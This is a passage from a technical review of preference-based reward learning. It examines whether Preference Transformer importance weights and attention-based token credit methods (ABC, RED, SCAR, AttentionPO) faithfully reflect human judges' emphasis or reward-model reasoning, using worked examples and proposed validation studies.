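### Players are not judges

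In the eye-tracking study that Kim and colleagues cite, it is only a hypothesis that players take more time and make more eye movements in high-stakes states. That study, *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), recorded 117 hours of play by four amateurs across 20 Atari games. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, so the recordings show how long each decision took. The paper illustrates the hypothesis with two states from Frostbite. A simple one took a single glance and 217 milliseconds, while a complicated one took several eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds. The complicated state needed more planning, but more wasn't necessarily at stake.

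Zhang and colleagues found that adding predicted gaze positions to an imitation agent improved its prediction of players' actions by 7% on average and its game scores by 115%. So gaze contains useful information about decisions, but these experiments used it to find the important parts of the screen, not the important moments in a game.

Judges evaluate what has already happened and, unlike players, don't have to decide what to do next. In the maze clip from the start of this reference, someone controlling the robot might think hardest just before the bad foothold at step 55, and would have nothing left to decide by step 70, when the robot flips over. A judge might hardly notice the foothold and reject the clip because of the flip. Judges' eye movements would be more relevant, but judges would probably look at the robot throughout, whichever moment determined their choice.

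### Whose preferences the weights came from

Most of the published weights could not have come from what a human judge emphasized, because either no human labelled the pairs or the weights came from another source.

| Study | Who labelled the pairs | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The researchers; a scripted teacher in a separate comparison | Preference labels |
| Zhao and colleagues (PrefMMT) | Kim and colleagues' human labels | Preference labels, through attention inside the network |
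| Zhang and Kashima | A program | Preference labels |
| Verma and Metcalf (Hindsight PRIOR) | A scripted teacher | A model that predicts the next state |
| Gao and colleagues (SPW) | A scripted teacher; experienced annotators for two tasks | Expert recordings |
| Ni and colleagues (CoRe) | A vision-language model | The vision-language model |

A scripted teacher is built to count every step equally, but a single step can still decide which clip it prefers. If the rewards in a clip are 0, 0, 5 and 0, the third step accounts for the whole total, and a model trained on such labels may learn a large weight for that step. The large weight would show where the teacher's reward was high, but it could not show that a person paid special attention to that step.

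Kim and colleagues made the remaining labels themselves. Labelling 1,000 pairs for a large maze took one to two hours, or about four to seven seconds per pair, which is roughly the time it takes to watch two three-second clips. The judges' written criteria mentioned both the robot's direction and falls, so both published spikes, at the turn and at the flip, occur at events the criteria had already mentioned. Even if the weights do reflect the judges' responses, they may show what the criteria emphasised rather than what people notice unprompted.

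### What disagreement with a scripted teacher shows

Kim and colleagues compared their own labels with a scripted teacher's and describe the disagreement as "quite high across all tasks". In one maze pair, the scripted teacher prefers the clip in which the robot gets closer to the goal, although the robot has flipped over, while the human judge prefers the other clip. In a pair from the Walker2d task, the scripted teacher ignores a fall. Kim and colleagues argue that the scripted teacher does not account for the context of the behaviour, so tests with scripted labels can be misleading.

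This is a good reason to use human labels, but it isn't evidence for unequal weights. The human judge cared about falling, and the benchmark's reward didn't penalise it enough. A scripted teacher with a large penalty for every step the robot spends on its back would also reject the flipped robot, while still counting all steps equally. To show that people weight steps unequally, a study would have to find choices that equal weights can't explain under any sensible set of step rewards.

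The policy scores are a less direct test. If the Preference Transformer does well because it captures what human judges emphasize, its lead over the two equal-weight models should be larger with human labels than with scripted ones. The maze and locomotion averages both show this pattern. The table gives the lead in points.

| Tasks | Compared with | Lead with human labels | Lead with scripted labels |
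|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Model without history | 29.2 | 23.7 |
| AntMaze | LSTM | 25.1 | 11.0 |
| Locomotion | Model without history | 21.3 | 0.5 |
| Locomotion | LSTM | 12.7 | −5.5 |

The evidence is weak, though. In the maze tasks, most of the lead over the model without history persists when the labels are scripted and so contain no human emphasis. Most of the change in the lead over the LSTM comes from one maze dataset, where the LSTM averaged 67 with scripted labels and 20 with human ones. In the locomotion tasks, the lead over the model without history depends heavily on one unstable Hopper dataset. Hejna and Sadigh's better-tuned equal-weight model also closed the gap using the same human labels.

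### Asking people which steps mattered

A judge could mark the important steps. Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, adds such marks to the training of a reward model. The judge chooses between two clips of up to 50 steps and marks every step in both clips 1 if it mattered to the choice or 0 if it didn't.

The reward model has no importance weights. For each step, Karalus computes how fast the step reward changes when each number in the state and action changes slightly, averages this over 16 noisy copies of the input, and adds up the absolute values. Call the result $\xi_t$. The total loss is

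$$L=L_{\text{preference}}+0.25\,L_{\text{annotation}}+0.23\,L_{\text{structural}}.$$

The annotation loss pushes $\xi_t$ up at marked steps and down at unmarked ones. The structural loss pushes all the values towards zero, because people usually mark only a few steps.

No people took part in the experiments. A program chose between the clips using the ground-truth reward. The marked steps were those that most affected a previously trained policy, so they did not show why a person or the program preferred a clip. With 700 comparisons and ten runs per task, all three simulated robots (Walker, HalfCheetah and Hopper) learned faster on average with the marks. Only the Hopper result was conclusive, because the confidence intervals overlapped on the other two. Long-run performance was the same with and without marks. Karalus also simulated several kinds of human error, and the marks clearly helped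 in quite a few of those cases.

The method also equates importance with sensitivity, which can be a mistake. Suppose a model gives a reward of −5 to every pose in which the robot is upside down. Slightly moving a leg of the upside-down robot doesn't change the reward, so $\xi_t$ is close to zero at these steps, even though they are the reason the clip has a low score. A judge would probably mark them, and the annotation loss would then make the model's reward vary between upside-down poses for no good reason.

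Testing the importance weights against the marks requires keeping the marks out of training. A model trained to agree with the marks will agree with them to some extent, and that agreement would not show that the model had learned the deciding moments from preferences alone.

Other researchers have asked people for different kinds of explanation. Karalus describes a 2018 system by Basu and colleagues in which people said which feature had influenced their choice between two trajectories, and a 2023 system by Gajcin and colleagues in which people selected a part of a trajectory they disliked. People also gave the reasons used in the 2026 paper on reason-guided reward modelling, discussed earlier, but those reasons apply to whole clips.

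People's explanations can also be wrong. After making their choice in the cold-water experiment, most students said the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall, and six of the 32 said it had been shorter than the other trial. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that the preference for the longer trial may have affected some of these judgements. A judge who marks the deciding step after choosing a clip may also pick a moment that justifies the choice.

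### Judging by regret

The weighted models keep the idea that judges respond to rewards and change how much each reward counts. Knox and colleagues instead change what the judge responds to. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning the total reward an agent could expect from there if it always acted as well as possible. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a step is

$$\text{regret}_t=V^*(s_t)-\big[r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})\big].$$

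The regret of a step is how much the agent lost by not taking the best available action, so it is zero if the agent took that action. A segment's regret is the sum over its steps. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between the two segments' regrets and favors the segment with the lower regret.

Suppose a robot in a maze gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, so the value of a state is minus the number of steps still needed. In segment A, the robot starts ten steps from the goal and makes one wrong move.

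| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance after the step | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | |
| Reward | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| Regret | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In segment B, the robot starts from the same place and walks straight towards the goal, so its total reward is also −5 but its regret is 0. The summed-reward model predicts even odds, while the regret model predicts that the judge prefers B with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx0.88$. Reweighting the true rewards would not help, because every weighted average of −1s is −1.

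A Preference Transformer can still learn to predict these choices, because it also learns the rewards. It could give every step in B a reward of 0 and use either of these versions for A:

| Version | Weights | Learned rewards | Score of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.2 at every step | 0, 0, −10, 0, 0 | −2 |
| Weight on the mistake | 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, −3.33, 0, 0 | −2 |

Both versions predict a preference for B with a probability of 0.88. If training produced the uneven version, its weight curve would spike where the robot turned the wrong way. The wrong turn did decide the choice, but the judge in this example counted regret equally at every step. The spike would therefore be no evidence that people give some moments extra weight, though most readers would find it convincing. The learned rewards would also measure how bad each decision was. *Learning Optimal Advantage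 from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* describes this confusion of advantage with reward in models without importance weights.

Regret also gives a different answer about the robot that flips over. The mistake was the foothold, and the flip itself adds no regret because by then no action could have prevented it. If the judges worked through the clip decision by decision, the foothold should be the critical event. But the intermediate values in the sum cancel, leaving

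$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big[\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big].$$

A judge who missed the foothold could therefore make the same choice just by noticing that the robot started in a good position and ended on its back. So the choices can't show whether the judge responded to the foothold.

There is some evidence that people consider where a clip starts and ends. Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game in which each move had a cost or benefit in dollars. Although these people had learned the value of every move, they did not simply add up the values. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, they tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the van's position, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

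The game was designed to make bad behaviour easy to spot, and the regret model assumes that judges can recognise good decisions. Good decisions may be harder to recognise with a four-legged robot, because few people could say which foothold was best. Knox and colleagues also expect that training and interface design can influence whether people judge decisions or outcomes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores steering people towards a particular preference model. If this works, the critical moment in a clip depends partly on what the researchers told the judge to look for.

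### A study that would settle the match

To test the match directly, researchers could recruit judges from outside the team. The instructions should explain the task without mentioning falls or turns. Before anyone has seen the weights, each judge would choose between two clips and then mark the moment in either clip that decided the choice, or say that no single moment did. Researchers would train the model only on the choices, then compare its weights with the marks on clips left out of training.

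Several judges should mark the same clips, because people may disagree. If two judges mark moments within ten steps of each other in only 40% of clips, we can't reasonably expect the weights to match a judge's marks much more often.

The researchers would then count how often the largest weight falls within ten steps of a judge's mark. They could estimate the chance rate by comparing each clip's weights with the marks from a different clip, which accounts for any general tendency to mark the end of a clip. With 200 clips, a match rate of 30% would have a standard error of about three percentage points, so it would be easy to distinguish from a chance rate of 15%. They should also measure the match rate of a simple rule, such as picking the step where the robot's body moves fastest, because people and networks may both respond to sudden movements.

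People can be wrong about their own reasons, so researchers should check some of the marks with edited clips. If judges say that a fall near the end decided their choice, researchers can end both clips just before the fall and show them to new judges. If the first judges were right, the preference should weaken or reverse more often than when researchers remove an equally long stretch that nobody marked.

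A last control would be to train the same model on a scripted teacher's labels for the same clips. If the resulting weights matched the human marks just as well, the robot's motion or the network's design could explain the match without human emphasis.

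## Does attention show which words drove a language model's reward?

When a language model writes a reply, the trajectory is a text and each time step adds one token. The reward model is usually a second language model with an extra layer that turns its vector at the last token into a single score. During reinforcement learning, the policy normally receives this score only at the last token, and the score alone doesn't identify which of perhaps 200 tokens were responsible for it. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposed Attention Based Credit (ABC), a method that spreads the score over the tokens according to the reward model's attention.

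### Sharing out the score

ABC takes the attention that the last token pays to each token of the reply in the reward model's last layer. It averages these values over the layer's heads, which are parallel attention operations, and rescales them to add up to one. If $\alpha_t$ is the resulting share of token $t$ in a reply of $T$ tokens and $R$ is the reply's score, the reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t=\beta\,\alpha_t R+(1-\beta)\,\mathbb 1[t=T]\,R,$$

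where $\mathbb 1[t=T]$ is 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the usual sparse reward, and $\beta=1$ shares out the whole score by attention. The reward model computes the attention anyway when it scores the reply, so the method costs almost nothing.

Suppose the reply is the film review "Clever but dull." Its four tokens, including the full stop, have shares of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, and the score is −1. With $\beta=1$, the rewards are −0.3, −0.1, −0.4 and −0.2. "Clever" gets the second-largest penalty, although it is probably the most positive word in the review. The shares can't be negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score. Chan and colleagues list this restriction among their method's limitations, and Hindsight PRIOR's targets also had it.

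### Does it improve training?

Chan and colleagues tested ABC on three tasks. A small model, GPT-2, wrote positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Two larger models summarised Reddit posts and answered users' questions. All three learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the average reward during training, where "equal shares" means every token gets $1/T$ of the score.

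| Task | Sparse reward | Equal shares | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

The difference on summaries is within the margin of error. In dialogue, equal shares achieved 0.66 of ABC's 0.77-point gain, so most of the benefit came from having some reward at every token. When Chan and colleagues made the film reviews longer, training often failed with the sparse reward but remained stable with both equal shares and ABC. An automatic judge preferred the ABC model's dialogue replies to the sparse-reward model's 69% of the time, but that comparison didn't include equal shares.

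The film reviews are better evidence that it matters where the attention falls. On that task, equal shares did worse than the sparse reward, and shares based on the policy's attention instead of the reward model's did only slightly better than equal shares. The reward model's attention therefore seems useful for training on this task, though it doesn't necessarily show which words produced the score.

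Results from other teams vary. In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Chan and colleagues' code for film reviews and dialogue, and measured rewards on test prompts after training. Equal shares beat the sparse reward on film reviews (7.73 against 6.86) but lost to it in dialogue (6.17 against 6.93). Chan and colleagues had found the opposite on both tasks. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that ABC did modestly better than the sparse reward in dialogue (6.24 against 5.94). ABC did worse than the sparse reward in the experiments on RED, the method that credits each token with the change in score it causes.

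### What the guarantee covers

Chan and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal under ABC's rewards is also optimal under the original reward. The reason is simple when there is no discounting, meaning that early and late rewards count equally. The rewards for a finished reply add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t=\beta R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t+(1-\beta)R=R.$$

Every reply keeps its original total, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. A simpler version of the method adds the shares to the full score at the end, which doubles every total to $2R$ but also leaves the ranking unchanged.

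The argument requires only that the shares add up to one, so it would also hold for random shares or with the whole score on the first token. The guarantee therefore means that bad attention weights don't change the goal of training, but it is not evidence that the weights are good.

Potential shaping also makes training gains harder to interpret. PPO adjusts the policy using each token's advantage, which here is how much the token improves the expected outcome. Li and colleagues, who developed RED, show that potential shaping leaves the exact advantages unchanged. But PPO estimates them with a value network that predicts future reward, so redistribution can help by making those predictions easier. Chan and colleagues found that ABC greatly reduced the value network's error in dialogue. However, a reward can be easy to predict even when it is assigned to the wrong words.

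### Why attention is a weaker explanation here

In the Preference Transformer, each attention weight multiplies a single number, the step reward, and the products add up exactly to the segment score. A language model's reward has no such breakdown. Its attention weights multiply long vectors, and a token can receive a lot of attention even if its vector contains little that affects the scoring layer's output. Averaging the weights over heads hides more information, because a word may raise the score through one head and lower it through another.

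By the last layer, the earlier layers have mixed information between tokens many times. The vector at a full stop may summarise the whole sentence, so attention to the full stop can draw on the words before it. Each layer also adds its output to the existing vector, so anything the last token picked up in earlier layers can reach the score without passing through the last layer's attention. The text classifiers in the earlier debate about attention usually had only one attention layer, and even their weights corresponded only loosely to individual words.

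Cao and colleagues use a review to illustrate the problem. It calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but ends by praising "a deeply powerful and moving story". ABC gave much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to the important words before it.

Attention can also concentrate on tokens for reasons unrelated to their content. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured attention in a language model prompted to compare two replies. The first token of a reply received 12.6% of the attention, and the second 3.4%. This is an attention sink, the heavy attention that language models commonly give to initial tokens. Huang and colleagues found that these tokens were mostly just the start of an opening phrase.

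### Credit from changes in the score

An alternative to using attention is to change the text and see how the score changes. Suppose a reward model gives 0 to an empty reply, −0.2 to "not", −1.0 to "bad" and 0.5 to "not bad". Each word lowers the score on its own, but together they raise it, so it is unclear how much of the 0.5 to attribute to each word.

RED adds the words in the order in which they appear. The score goes from 0 to −0.2 to 0.5, so "not" gets −0.2 and "bad" gets 0.7. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, average over all the orders in which the words could have arrived. For a reply made of a set $N$ of $n$ words, the credit for word $i$ is

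$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[R(S\cup\{i\})-R(S)\big],$$

where $R(S)$ is the score of the text with only the words in $S$. If "not" comes first, it changes the score by −0.2, and if it comes second, by $0.5-(-1.0)=1.5$. The average is 0.65. The same calculation gives "bad" −0.15. A third option is to delete each word from the full reply.

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
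|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, with shares of 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| RED | −0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Shapley values | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.50 |
| Deleting one word | 1.50 | 0.70 | 2.20 |

The last three rows all correctly describe the same reward model, but they measure different things. RED's numbers show how the score changed as the text grew. Deletion shows how much the finished reply's score depended on each word, and Shapley values average each word's effect over every combination of the other words. Anyone who claims that a word "drove" the reward therefore needs to specify the comparison, and the attention shares don't correspond to any such comparison.

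A shared weakness of these methods is that they need the reward model to score texts unlike those it was trained on. RED scores unfinished replies, and Nikulkov's experiments showed that such scores can be unreliable. SCAR, Cao and colleagues' method for computing Shapley values, replaces missing words with blank spaces. A change in the score may then be partly due to the strangeness of the text.

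Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because a reply of 20 tokens has $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations of tokens. SCAR therefore groups the tokens of longer replies into phrases or sentences. It also uses an approximation called Owen values, which treats distant groups as blocks, so the computation grows with the square of the number of units. On summaries, SCAR gained less reward per hour of computing than ABC when it worked token by token, but more when it worked phrase by phrase.

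In the film review, SCAR gave its largest credit, 4.0, to "moving" and negative credit to "disturbing to sit through". It also gave 0.8 to the full stop, slightly more than to "story". Credit for punctuation may be accurate if the reward model scores complete sentences higher.

### Training results for RED and SCAR

Li and colleagues compared RED with ABC and the sparse reward on a question-answering task. The table gives average test scores for policies trained with PPO.

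| Starting model | Sparse reward | ABC | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 |
| LLaMA 3 | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 |

On summaries, ABC also scored slightly below the sparse reward with both models. Li and colleagues suggest that attention misled the policy because it didn't capture the true credit.

Another of their experiments complicates this explanation. They added random noise to RED's token rewards, as large as the normal variation within a reply, and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total the same. RED still beat the sparse reward. Some of the signal remains after this change, since the noisy rewards have a correlation of about 0.7 with the originals, but the result shows that a policy can improve even when many individual tokens get the wrong credit.

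SCAR also did better than the sparse reward on all three tasks: 9.27 against 6.86 on film reviews, 4.35 against 1.60 on summaries and 7.31 against 6.93 in dialogue. Language-model judges preferred its summaries to ABC's 60% of the time and its dialogue replies 55% of the time. These results show that SCAR's rewards are useful for training. The argument that they are faithful relies on how SCAR calculates credit and on the one worked example.

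### When less faithful credit trains better

Training and explanation can require different kinds of credit. Suppose a reply wrongly begins with "No" and then defends that answer for three sentences. Changing only the first word to "Yes" would make the reply contradict itself, and the reward model might not score it any higher. But if the policy had started with "Yes", it would probably have written a different and better reply. In training, credit for choosing "No" depends on what the policy would have written after a different first word, whereas explaining the reward model's score concerns the finished text. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) similarly warns against treating predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution as a single quantity called credit.

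Koo and colleagues estimate each token's credit by masking different sets of tokens and fitting a simple linear model to the resulting scores. One method they use is SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and the other is LIME. They then apply a softmax, which removes the signs. If three tokens have credits of 2, 0 and −2, their shares of the score become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The harmful token then gets a small reward instead of a penalty when the score is positive, and the most helpful token gets the largest penalty when the score is negative.

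Without further tuning, these shares weren't clearly better for training than attention. On one dialogue dataset, the policy trained with SHAP beat the starting model in 54% of comparisons, and the policy trained with ABC did so in 51%. On another dataset, the figures were 54% for SHAP and 61% for ABC. A mixture of SHAP, LIME and the sparse reward did better than ABC on both, at 56% and 65%. Koo and colleagues chose the mixture's proportions to give the highest reward on validation data, so they selected for training performance rather than faithfulness.

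Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the fall in the score when a padding token replaces it. They estimate the influence of all the tokens at once from the gradient of the score, which avoids scoring the text again for each token. Their reward model scores each step of a solution to a maths problem. If a step has score $R_s$ and its tokens have influences $I_t$, the token rewards are

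$$r_t=R_s\,(1+0.5\,w_t),\qquad w_t=\frac{|I_t|}{\sum_{t'}|I_{t'}|}.$$

Suppose the step's score is 1 and its two tokens have influences of 3 and −1. The weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the rewards are 1.375 and 1.125. The second token lowered the score but receives a bonus for being influential. Keeping the signs, which are essential for explaining what a token did, would give it 0.875. Wu and colleagues tried this and found that the policy learned less well, perhaps because the positive and negative amounts within a step don't balance.

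Adding these token rewards raised one model's average on seven maths benchmarks from 48.0 to 53.8. The comparison model learned only from whether its final answers were correct, while the new rewards also contained the scores for each step. The gain therefore combines the effect of adding step scores with the effect of dividing them among tokens.

### Attention weights in preference optimisation

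Huang and colleagues use attention without a separate reward model. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of replies by treating its own probabilities as a reward. The implied score of a reply is the sum, over its tokens, of how much more likely the trained model is to write each token than the original model was. Their method, AttentionPO, adds a weight $a_t$ to each token:

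$$S=c\,T\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\,(\log p_t-\log q_t),\qquad \sum_t a_t=1.$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model in training gives to token $t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens, $q_t$ is the original model's probability for the same token, and $c$ is a constant. Equal weights of $1/T$ give ordinary DPO. The formula is a weighted sum of step rewards, as in the Preference Transformer, but the weights aren't learned during training.

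The importance weights come from the original model. Huang and colleagues show it both replies, ask which is better and record the last-layer attention from its one-token answer to every token of each reply. They repeat this with the replies in the opposite order and average the results. To reduce the effect of the attention sink, they reset the first token's weight to $1/T$. The prompt doesn't include which reply the dataset marks as preferred, so these weights, like others computed without the labels, can't show why a labeller preferred a reply. The labels came from GPT-4's grades for one starting model and from a reward model for the other, not from people.

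The table compares AttentionPO with DPO on three benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard give percentage win rates against versions of GPT-4, and AlpacaEval corrects for length. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10. Both starting models are 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
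| Base, fine-tuned | None | 9.2 | 5.47 | 9.9 |
| Base, fine-tuned | DPO | 22.9 | 6.54 | 38.5 |
| Base, fine-tuned | AttentionPO | 21.6 | 6.52 | 49.7 |
| Instruct | None | 33.6 | 6.78 | 37.6 |
| Instruct | DPO | 49.0 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| Instruct | AttentionPO | 60.8 | 7.19 | 52.1 |

AttentionPO was clearly better than DPO in three of the six comparisons and slightly worse in the other three. It had the best average rank of the 13 training methods in the study. Huang and colleagues took the settings for DPO from an earlier paper, so the weights may not be the only difference between the two methods.

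They also tried other sources of weights on the Instruct model. Attention from the last layer worked best, followed by the first layer and then the middle layers. The first layer's result is surprising if the weights are supposed to reflect a comparison of the replies. In that layer the network hasn't yet combined any tokens, so the attention to a word can depend only on the word, its position and the token that attends to it.

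Attention rollout, which combines the attention of all the layers, lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 60.8% to 54.8% and also did worse on the other two benchmarks. Yet Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which combined attention agreed better with known measures of word importance than raw attention did. Asking the model to rate the importance of each part of a reply raised the win rate on Arena-Hard to 61.4% but lowered the scores on the other two benchmarks. That version used only about a sixth of the data, because the model often failed to reproduce the replies accurately. None of these comparisons includes shuffled attention weights.

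The tokens with the highest average weights include "Yes", "No", "True", "False" and "Neutral". These words may decide whether an answer is right, but reply length could also explain their high averages. The weights in each reply add up to one, so the average weight is 0.2 in a five-token reply and 0.004 in a 250-token reply. Words such as "Neutral" probably occur often in very short answers to classification questions, where the average weight is high. Multiplying each weight by the length of its reply before averaging would remove this effect. Huang and colleagues describe the debate over attention as unsettled and "do not explicitly assume the interpretability of attentions".

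### Testing the credit directly

One could test whether ABC's shares are faithful to the reward model by deleting tokens in order of their share, much like replacing parts of a robot's segment in order of weight. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes tests of this kind for language models that classify texts, and compares methods including attention, several gradient methods and a random order. It also notes that when a method spreads credit over many words, small amounts of noise can change their order, so the method may do badly even if its credits are nearly right. Deletion tests would also favour Shapley values to some extent, because both rely on removing words.

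The score of a one-word reply doesn't have to be divided among words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ranks single tokens by the score they get as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed sharply among ten reward models, even among models from the same developer. Such rankings show directly which words a reward model favours, but only in isolation. In the earlier example, "bad" would rank low by itself, although adding it after "not" raised the score by 0.7.
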